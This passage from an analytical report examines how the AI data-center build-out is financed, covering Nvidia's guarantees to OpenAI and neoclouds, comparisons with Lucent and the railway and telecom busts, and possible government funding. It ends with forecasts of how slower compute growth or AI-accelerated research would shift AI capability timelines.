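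Nvidia then offered to guarantee some of OpenAI's bills instead of providing more cash. The companies discussed a $250 billion guarantee, which had fallen below $120 billion by mid-August, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). The signed version caps Nvidia's payments at $105 billion and covers parts of OpenAI's rent and power bills for 4.25 gigawatts at an Ohio campus, which OpenAI will lease from the developer SB Energy. In return, the campus will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. The first 800 megawatts should be running by 2028, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

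Nvidia is unlikely to owe close to the full $105 billion. Each building's guarantee starts when its lease does and shrinks over 20 years as OpenAI pays rent. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, and then only the difference between a guaranteed value and what a new tenant or a sale brings in (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In*). S&P counts the guarantee as $4.2 billion of extra Nvidia debt in the financial year ending in January 2029, rising to about $37.7 billion three years later. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but it may not be able to after a default.

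AMD's deal with OpenAI works like a discount. AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price rises, with the last batch requiring a price of $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because their stakes shrink. American accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a reduction in revenue, so AMD's sales figures should reflect the cost. Nvidia gets OpenAI shares for its money, so its investment doesn't reduce its reported revenue.

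Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), on top of its $121 billion commitment to Google. The roughly $73 billion of investment that the two companies have announced would cover only a third of those commitments, even if they pay all of it. Customers or other investors would have to supply the rest.

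A signed contract can also guarantee less spending than its headline figure. Anthropic's rental of xAI's Colossus could cost up to $45 billion, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital.

Investors' profits can include gains on these stakes. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, when its net income was $30.3 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026). None of that gain was cash. Microsoft uses a different accounting method, under which it records its share of OpenAI's losses.

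Microsoft's deal with OpenAI has also become much less circular. In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI, so most of that money must have come from OpenAI's customers and newer investors. OpenAI has since promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### Nvidia and the smaller clouds

Lenders usually want a neocloud to have one strong customer signed up for years before they finance its data center. Nvidia now offers a substitute by promising to pay for part of the computing capacity if nobody else rents it, and it takes a share of the revenue above a set minimum. The neocloud can sell the capacity to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said the company would be paid twice, first for the hardware and then through the rent.

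The quarterly report from NVIDIA (2026) lists $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments for customers and partners as of August, of which $105 billion is for OpenAI's campus. The other $59.5 billion consists of the $36 billion of computing purchases, $20 billion of leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others, and $3.5 billion of guarantees on neoclouds' leases. The Information's headline, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, therefore overstates how much of this support goes to smaller clouds.

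Nvidia has become more cautious since then. Kress said in November that the OpenAI guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and chip purchases were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia's promises to neoclouds now have similar conditions, so a neocloud that can't raise money can't count on Nvidia to rescue it.

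### How much of the build-out suppliers support

A narrow estimate counts only the cash that suppliers have invested. Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares in other companies in the six months to July and invested another $15.4 billion in the next three. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and made a first payment of $15 billion to OpenAI, out of a possible $50 billion. Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic. These investments total about $88 billion, or 8 percent of Goldman's $1.1 trillion estimate of AI investment in 2026. Adding the $26 billion of shares that chip and cloud companies bought from Anthropic in November raises the figure to 10 percent. The estimate is a little too high because Nvidia also invests in companies that don't buy its chips.

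The narrow estimate leaves out the data centers that cloud companies build because a lab has promised to rent them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing bills should rise by roughly $55 billion in 2026, to about $80 billion. At $11 billion a year per gigawatt, the increase would rent about 5 gigawatts, which would cost $190 billion to build, or 17 percent of the year's AI investment. That share is probably an upper limit for the two labs, since their own sales pay part of the rent.

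Nvidia's forecast implies a similar share for the following year. Kress expects total sales to grow about 70 percent, with labs that need Nvidia's financial backing accounting for about a quarter of its business. If the current quarter's sales at least match the last one's, those labs' purchases will come to about $175 billion or more. Adding buildings and power, at a third of the total, brings this to roughly $260 billion, or 15 percent of the $1.8 trillion that Goldman forecasts for 2027. Supplier finance therefore supports about a tenth to a sixth of AI spending. Most of the build-out would go ahead without it, but the two labs would probably have to grow much more slowly.

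Nvidia's share purchases over those nine months equaled about 20 percent of its $294 billion in sales. The labs depend on suppliers more than Nvidia depends on the labs. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, and Amazon's and Google's recent payments bring the total to almost $80 billion. That is about as much as OpenAI and Anthropic will spend on computing in 2026, and about twice OpenAI's yearly operating loss at its recent pace.

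### What happened to Lucent and Nortel

Critics compare these deals with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, then the largest American maker of telephone equipment, lent money to new phone companies so they could buy its products. By September 2000 it had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, of which they had used about $2 billion. Its sales that year were $33.8 billion.

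Many of the new phone companies had few customers. When investors stopped funding them in 2000 and 2001, the companies stopped ordering equipment and couldn't repay their loans. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001, owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent went from a profit of $1.2 billion in its 2000 financial year to a loss of $16.2 billion the next, and its yearly sales had fallen to $12.3 billion by 2002. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised customers about $3.1 billion in financing, a tenth of its sales. Nortel's sales fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to under $11 billion in 2002.

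The unpaid loans were a small part of the damage. Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts over two years, while its yearly sales fell by more than $20 billion. Sales would have fallen even without the loans, because other investors had also been funding the new phone companies. But the loans made demand look stronger than it was, which encouraged equipment makers to expand.

Nvidia's promises are larger than Lucent's relative to sales but much smaller relative to profit.

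| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, guarantees and purchase promises to customers | $8.1 billion | about $150 billion |
| As a share of yearly sales | 24% | 38% |
| Time needed to earn that much profit | almost 7 years | about 7 months |

Nvidia's sales and profit are for the first nine months of its financial year, scaled up to twelve, and the $150 billion leaves out its shareholdings. Nvidia could survive paying out the whole $150 billion if it kept earning at this rate, but a bust that triggered the guarantees would also cut its profits. Nvidia also had $279 billion of orders and commitments with its own suppliers in July, and it would have to honor many of them even if its customers stopped buying.

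### Which reading fits

Nvidia rejects the term "circular financing". Kress told analysts that the labs are growing faster than their credit allows, that Nvidia's investments are a small fraction of its expected free cash flow, and that it could move the chips to other customers. It is mostly fair to describe the investments as surplus profit, since Nvidia returned about $74 billion to shareholders in the same nine months, more than the $58 billion it spent on shares in other companies. But it also borrowed $25 billion in June, so it wasn't relying on spare cash alone.

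The venture investor Tunguz (2026) is more skeptical. He pointed out that Nvidia gave buyers more time to pay, and its customers took 60 days in the quarter to July, up from 45. By October they owed it $81 billion. The comparison with Lucent is weak here, because Nvidia offers the longer terms only to companies with investment-grade ratings, while Lucent lent to start-ups.

Nvidia says that customers' forecasts would double its growth next year and that it can deliver only about 70 percent more. If its financing had created this demand, it would have chips to spare. While chips are scarce, supplier finance mostly determines who gets them. The exclusivity clause in Ohio suggests that Nvidia also wants to keep OpenAI from choosing rival chips. But Nvidia warns in its quarterly report that labs and neoclouds lack the credit to build what they need, and that this may limit its sales. Some of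 Nvidia's future demand therefore depends on its support.

A more direct test is whether the labs' sales to their own customers cover their computing bills, and the two largest labs differ on this. Anthropic's sales more than cover its bill, so its suppliers are investing in a business that could already pay them. OpenAI's sales will cover only about 70 percent of its bill for 2026. OpenAI therefore resembles Lucent's customers more than Anthropic does, although it has far more paying customers than Winstar had.

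Independent lenders also treat borrowers very differently. Nvidia offered to cover up to a quarter of each deal on its $500 billion platform, but Cape Fear Advisors cites press reports that the lenders wanted more protection. Yet four of the platform's six firms joined a lease of computing equipment to SpaceX that could reach $51.3 billion and relies mainly on SpaceX's credit. The lenders evidently had money for AI equipment but didn't think the chips, even with Nvidia's partial backing, were enough security for a weaker borrower.

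A high enough credit rating would be the clearest sign that OpenAI no longer needs Nvidia's support. The Ohio guarantees end if OpenAI earns the rating the contract requires, because the landlord could then rely on OpenAI to pay the rent.

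## Governments as a source of money

Governments can usually borrow at lower interest rates than any lab or neocloud, and they can fund projects that never earn a profit. Someone who doubts that investors will fund a trillion-dollar build-out may therefore still expect it to happen, with governments covering the shortfall.

### The national-security case

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, argues that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects AI to have frightened officials by then, perhaps by hacking critical systems or helping novices make bioweapons. Congress would then appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture that works with the Defense Department much as Boeing does.

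He bases the speed of this response on the Covid pandemic, when Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of output within weeks. *Three world wars* (Hall and Sargent, 2022) gives figures that roughly support him. The main relief law of March 2020 authorized $2 trillion, about 9 percent of a year's output, and the total passed 21 percent by the end of 2021. But much of that money went to households, the unemployed and small firms, who could spend it immediately, whereas chip factories take years to build.

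Aschenbrenner's reasons for government control are protection against spies, safety and a legitimate chain of command over a powerful weapon. He doesn't cite a shortage of private money. In his account, officials act after AI has made investors rich, when companies can easily raise money themselves. If AI disappointed, private money would run short, but Congress would also be harder to persuade to spend. Private funding could still fall short while the military case was strong, for example if a system was excellent at breaking into enemy networks and worth far more to an army than to paying customers.

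*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on an online forum, accepts that more investment will produce AGI and that military competition will depend on it, and disputes only the claim that a government takeover must follow.

### Checking the yardsticks

Aschenbrenner notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of American output in their peak years, and that the United States borrowed the equivalent of more than 60 percent of its output during the Second World War.

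*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a report for Congress, gives the same 0.4 percent for both programs. Epoch AI's figure of 0.8 percent for Apollo is higher partly because it covers all of NASA, and Apollo received $3.0 billion of the agency's $4.5 billion in 1966. The whole Apollo program cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $150 billion today, which is less than Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026.

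Each program had a single goal, and the government was its only customer. Stine contrasts them with the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s, which had to produce things that private buyers wanted. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky. It ended in 1986, after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration declined to support it. The corporation is a closer parallel to a government filling a gap in AI funding, and its history is discouraging.

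Aschenbrenner's wartime figure is also about right. Hall and Sargent estimate that the war cost the government about 130 percent of one year's output between September 1939 and August 1945, and they break down how the government paid for it.

| Source of money, 1939 to 1945 | Percent of a year's output |
|---|---|
| Higher taxes | 50 |
| Rise in privately held debt relative to output | 55 |
| Money creation | 11 |
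| Growth and inflation, which made the debt smaller relative to output | 25 |
| Other items | −11 |
| Total | 130 |

Debt and money creation together come to 66 percent. The rest of the table suggests that the effort would be hard to repeat. According to the Tax Foundation, federal receipts rose from 6.7 percent of output in 1941 to 19.8 percent in 1945. Lenders also lost money, because the government held interest rates down while prices rose. By 1951 a portfolio of federal bonds had lost 30 percent of its prewar value after inflation. Hall and Sargent think the government would find it harder to impose such losses now, because the market for its bonds has changed.

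### What a program of each size could cover

The House Budget Committee (2026) puts federal spending in 2026 at $7.4 trillion, or 23.3 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The table compares programs of three sizes with the world totals in the scenarios. The 2027 total appears in both scenarios, and the later totals are Aschenbrenner's.

| Share of US output | Dollars a year | Share of 2027's $1 trillion | Share of 2028's $2 trillion | Share of 2030's $8 trillion |
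|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (Manhattan or Apollo) | $128 billion | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| 1% | $320 billion | 32% | 16% | 4% |
| 3% | $960 billion | 96% | 48% | 12% |

A government would have to cover only the gap left after the four largest hyperscalers had spent all their operating cash flow. A program the size of Apollo would cover the 2027 gap of about $0.1 trillion, and one of 3 percent of output would cover the 2028 gap of $0.9 trillion. The 2030 gap of $6.2 trillion equals 19 percent of today's American output. The American government has borrowed that large a share of output in one year only during the Second World War. The Week's *How World War II reveals the actual limits of deficit spending* puts the peak wartime deficit at over 26 percent of output.

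A government could afford a single cluster much more easily. Buying Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster in stages over three years would take an average of 1 percent of output a year, with 1.8 percent in the last year. The $100 billion cluster that he thinks will probably be enough for AGI would take a smaller share of output than Apollo did at its peak, even if a government bought it in a single year.

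In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power a national project could buy. It assumed that the project would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. The project would then get as much computing power as $779 billion of hardware would provide at 2025 prices. Each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second, and using a different number format doubles that speed. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of capacity, the hardware would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

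As a check, the researchers assumed that the government pooled the Nvidia chips American companies were likely to buy anyway. That would give it the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their main estimate falls between the two results, at 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, which they thought the government could secure by using emergency powers to give its orders priority. A project funded at the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent of GDP would manage about half as much computing.

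The researchers assumed that investment and political support would be available, left out the effect of huge orders on chip prices, and noted that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. Developers usually need intermediate runs before a thousandfold increase, and more money can't easily shorten the time this takes. The United States had not pooled its companies' chips by December 2026, so the 2027 date now looks unattainable.

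Private spending has overtaken the assumed budget. Goldman estimates American AI investment in 2026 at $581 billion, 2.4 times as much. A government could help mostly by concentrating computing in one project. Epoch AI estimates that bringing the country's computing under one organization would multiply the largest project's share by four or five and speed up scaling by about a year, even without extra money. But many of those chips serve paying customers, and a project that took over OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing would have to replace the income they use to pay their cloud bills.

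### What governments have done

The largest American support for the build-out is the immediate tax deduction for equipment, which has lifted the hyperscalers' cash flow. Congress restored it in full in July 2025. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, buying $100 of servers reduces that year's tax by $21. Under the ordinary schedule, the first year's saving would be $4.20 and the other $16.80 would follow over five more years. The rule works like an interest-free loan of $16.80, which is worth about $2 to a company that would otherwise borrow at 6 percent.

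If two-thirds of this year's $581 billion goes to equipment, the rule leaves companies with about $65 billion of extra cash in 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026) shows that corporate income tax receipts fell by $88 billion, or 30 percent, in the first eight months of the fiscal year. That drop covers every industry, and the law changed other deductions too. The rule does little for OpenAI or a loss-making neocloud because they have no profits to deduct from. It therefore helps the companies that need outside money least.

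Direct support has been much smaller. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but it paid with grants it had already awarded. It also raised a tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent of their cost. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft will buy the reactor's power. Japan promised to put $550 billion into American projects, mostly as loans and guarantees from its state lenders, and power for AI is one of the intended uses.

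The U.S. government is a minor customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The total, at most $800 million, is less than three days of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined recent revenue. President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI and the national laboratories' computers for science, compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project but provided no new money.

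Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, have put in more. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped found Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, and has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In October 2025 a group that included MGX and BlackRock agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. The Gulf states' funds hold very roughly $5 trillion, so moving 5 percent of that into AI would supply a one-time $250 billion. That would cover more than a quarter of the 2028 gap but only 4 percent of the 2030 gap. These funds also invest for a return, and they might well withdraw at the same time as other investors.

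China relies much more on its state. Bank of America analysts estimated in mid-2025 that China would invest up to 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) in AI that year, with about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) coming from the government. The third round of its state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, and the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry over five years. The government's $56 billion is about 0.3 percent of Chinese output. If the American government supplied the same share of its country's AI investment, 57 percent, it would spend about $330 billion a year, or 1 percent of American output.

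### The "backstop" dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government for help financing its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would let OpenAI borrow more cheaply and cover more of the cost with debt.

The second effect matters more. On a five-year loan, cutting the interest rate from 8 to 5 percent lowers the yearly payment by only 8 percent. But if a guarantee persuades lenders to cover 90 percent of the price of chips instead of 70 percent, the same shareholders' money buys three times as many. A guarantee also adds little to the federal budget, which records the expected loss instead of the full loan. Taxpayers would lose most in a bust, when many guarantees would come due together.

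Friar withdrew the word within hours and said OpenAI wasn't seeking a government backstop. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier model developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories.

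OpenAI had already asked for a different kind of help in an October letter to the White House, which proposed extending the 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. The credit would cost about $200 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP, if it applied to all of this year's American AI investment. That is a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The money would go to companies that would have built anyway as well as to those that needed the help.

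Sacks's refusal applied to the failure of one company, so it is weak evidence of how the government would respond to a crash that threatened banks, insurers and pension funds. Governments have often rescued lenders after ruling it out. But such a rescue would protect existing lenders and wouldn't necessarily fund new chips.

### Debt, voters and delay

The government starts from a weak financial position. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports a deficit of $2.0 trillion in the first eleven months of the fiscal year. Federal debt held by the public should reach 101 percent of output at the end of that year and 108 percent by 2030, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Debt was 90 percent of output when the Second World War ended, by Hall and Sargent's slightly narrower measure.

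A program costing 0.4 percent of output a year would raise the deficit by about 6 percent, which is affordable. A program costing 3 percent would raise the deficit by nearly half. Its annual cost would be about the same as the $970 billion that the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026) says the government paid in interest in 2025, and three years of it would add about 9 percent of output to the debt. The government would also compete with companies for the same savings. Hatzius already attributes part of the rise in long-term interest rates to deficits and AI-linked borrowing, and a federal program would replace some of that AI-linked borrowing with larger deficits.

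Public opposition may not stop governments from funding AI. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. The historian Roger Launius found that most Americans polled in the 1960s didn't think the Apollo program was worth the cost, except around the first Moon landing. Congress paid for it anyway, because the Soviet Union had put a man in space first. A comparable Chinese success in AI could have the same effect.

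Slow legislation is a more serious problem for a scenario whose events are months apart. Senators introduced a bill to subsidize chip factories in June 2020, Congress funded it in August 2022, and Intel's award became final in November 2024. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. The Manhattan Project was also slow to start. Roosevelt gave final approval to build an atomic bomb in December 1942, more than three years after Einstein's letter warned him about one. Congress can act much faster in a crisis. It approved $700 billion for the banks in October 2008, less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. Even so, a program approved in 2027 would probably do little for a cluster due in 2028.

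*The AI guys meet national security*, a critical essay about Aschenbrenner, doubts that permits, environmental rules, antitrust law and polarized politics would stop impeding construction once officials took AI seriously. The federal government can override some of these obstacles. Epoch AI notes that the government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, more than 100 times during the pandemic. Such orders can redirect turbines from one buyer to another but don't increase the supply.

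Public money would also come with conditions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, and that setting up and securing a national project would be hard. Aschenbrenner wants extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in sealed facilities and limits on their freedom to leave. Such rules could slow research and drive away some of the people the project needs, many of them foreign. They could also shut out foreign money, since a project designed to keep foreign governments away from its models could hardly offer Gulf funds the stakes they now hold in the labs.

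## How a slowdown or a bust would move the dates

If investors supply less than a scenario needs and no government fills the gap, AI developers get fewer chips than planned. How far that moves the scenario's dates depends on how closely AI progress follows computing power, and on whether spending slows gradually or collapses.

### When computing power grows more slowly

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o1 model at 39 minutes for a 50 percent success rate. The horizon had been doubling every 218 days, and at that pace it would reach one month of work in late 2029, about 4.8 years after o1's release.

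Computing power grew exponentially over the same years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the horizon if that growth slowed. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, and A is the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on C. F is whatever function turns C and A into a time horizon. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve. This speed rises with E, the computing power used for experiments, and a larger β means good algorithms are harder to improve further. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At computing power's recent growth rate, settling takes only months.

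The researchers also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's research computing. The two equations then combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research computing power

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training computing power, adjusted for algorithms, rises by 1 percent. Since the horizon and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves that of the horizon. In this model, more computing power lengthens the horizon by allowing both larger training runs and more of the experiments that improve algorithms.

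The researchers estimate γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which implies that the horizon's growth rate is 0.89 times that of computing power. In OpenAI's own record the two grew at nearly the same rate, so the separate estimates fit the history reasonably well. If a lab's computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, the horizon doubles about every seven months. If that growth rate halves, computing power doubles each year and the horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

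To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and his coauthors compared models that shared the same algorithms but differed in computing power, using Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against computing power on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation.

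The lines flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3 on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for that raised the figure to 95 percent. The researchers don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families and some flattening remained. It also covers only one of the two channels, since it doesn't measure whether algorithms improve in step with the computing power spent on experiments.

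The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget through 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. In those projections, the budget stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50 percent success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. A one-week horizon at 50 percent success slips by only two years, because AI makes most of the progress toward it before 2028. Harder milestones slip more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

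These delays could be too short. An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) lets γ fall as computing power rises, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better and lengthens the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. But OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so the slowdown the study assumed for 2028 may come later or be milder.

### Can AI labor replace missing chips?

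The study leaves researchers out of its second equation. In its model, algorithms improve only through experiments on chips, so a lab that couldn't buy more chips couldn't make up for them by having AI systems do more of the research. The study calls this assumption contestable and says the model holds only until AI can speed up its own improvement without more chips, if that ever happens.

Adding human researchers would offset little of a slowdown in computing power. If algorithms depend on labor with a weight of 0.67 and on experiments with a weight of 0.33, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of computing power slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI systems could offset much more if they supplied the labor. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year, effective research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year,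 instead of 1.6-fold, to cancel the effect of halving that growth rate.

Research labor may have grown that fast at one company in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic showed outside researchers internal evidence, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The researchers saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress through better software would take a four- to ninefold increase in research labor at first, and that the increase is now perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

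Readers outside Anthropic can't check most of this, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. There are also other explanations for the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's speed-up could be the same change a year later, which would make it a one-time gain. More chips may also explain part of it, since Anthropic's quarterly computing bill rose from roughly $2 billion to $9.9 billion in a year, although much of that capacity serves customers.

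*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training. Scaling laws predict that each further increase in computing power reduces loss by less, but *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss began falling faster in OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithmic measure OpenAI uses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

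If chips alone drove progress, the drop in loss would be hard to explain without an enormous jump in computing power, but a one-time catch-up might account for it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining runs, then released two years of accumulated human research in one model around March 2026, using chips it hadn't been able to put to good use before. If so, the drop is no evidence that AI labor replaces chips, and the previously underused chips helped produce it.

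Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artifact, and that the test text, which comes from OpenAI's own code, is a small sample. Loss also misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a broad capability index and GPT-4o 127, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model gets rewards for solving tasks, produced much of the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes the same limitation while publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

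Broad capability indexes show no break like the one in the loss of OpenAI's language models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch, but this is only a hypothesis.

The study's premise of steady growth has also weakened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the AI 2027 forecasters put the horizon's doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. With the study's ratio of 0.89, a 4-month doubling time would require a lab's computing power to grow about tenfold a year, far faster than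 OpenAI's did. Something other than chip growth has therefore been speeding up progress, perhaps AI labor or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's contribution would shrink once it uses a large part of a lab's chips.

Economists had already found it hard to measure how far labor can replace chips in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labor could easily replace computing power. In another, which allowed for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the newest models, the two had to grow together. In July 2026 Whitfill and a METR colleague wrote in a research note (METR, 2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which his earlier model excludes.

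Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model also lets AI speed up research, takes a middle position that fits the evidence best. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress, mostly from more labor, rules out the strictest views about chip bottlenecks. Bottlenecks could still appear later, once AI labor has grown much further and experiments haven't. AI systems that do research also need chips. A lab that has to cut its computing budget therefore has to run fewer AI workers and fewer experiments, so labor and computing power are less independent than the formula suggests.

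The study's delays of four and seven years are therefore probably too long for a gradual slowdown that starts around 2028, but they are still a fair guide if the 2026 speed-up fades.

### What happened to railways and telecoms

Investment in a new technology has collapsed before, after British investors poured money into railway companies in the mid-1840s and after American investors did the same with telecom networks in the late 1990s.

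| | British railways | American telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly investment | about £44 million in 1847, or 7% of output | about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of output |
| Investment after the bust | roughly £10 million a year in the early 1850s | under $60 billion in 2003 |
| Size of the fall | about three-quarters | about half |
| Return to the peak, in money terms | not during the 1850s | not within two decades |

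Railway share prices peaked in 1845, two years before construction spending did, and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Spending kept rising because investors had bought shares for a small deposit and owed the rest in installments, which companies went on collecting and building with after investors lost confidence. AI companies have made similar promises, such as Meta's $183 billion of leases that haven't begun and Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion. These contracts would probably keep chips arriving for a year or more after share prices fell, unless the companies that signed them went bankrupt.

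Both busts left useful equipment behind. Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway in 1850, three times as much as in 1843, although companies abandoned many of the lines that Parliament had authorized. In the United States, most of the optical fiber that telecom companies had laid sat unused, but internet traffic kept roughly doubling every year, helped by low prices. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million.

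The comparison is less comforting for AI because rails and fiber last for decades. At Epoch AI's prices, about $24 billion of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site goes to servers and networking. If that equipment lost 28 percent of its value each year, it would be worth about a quarter of its price after four years. A long AI slump would leave behind mainly buildings and power connections. These could still speed up the recovery, because putting new chips into a finished building takes much less time than the roughly three years needed for a new data center.

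### Who would stop buying

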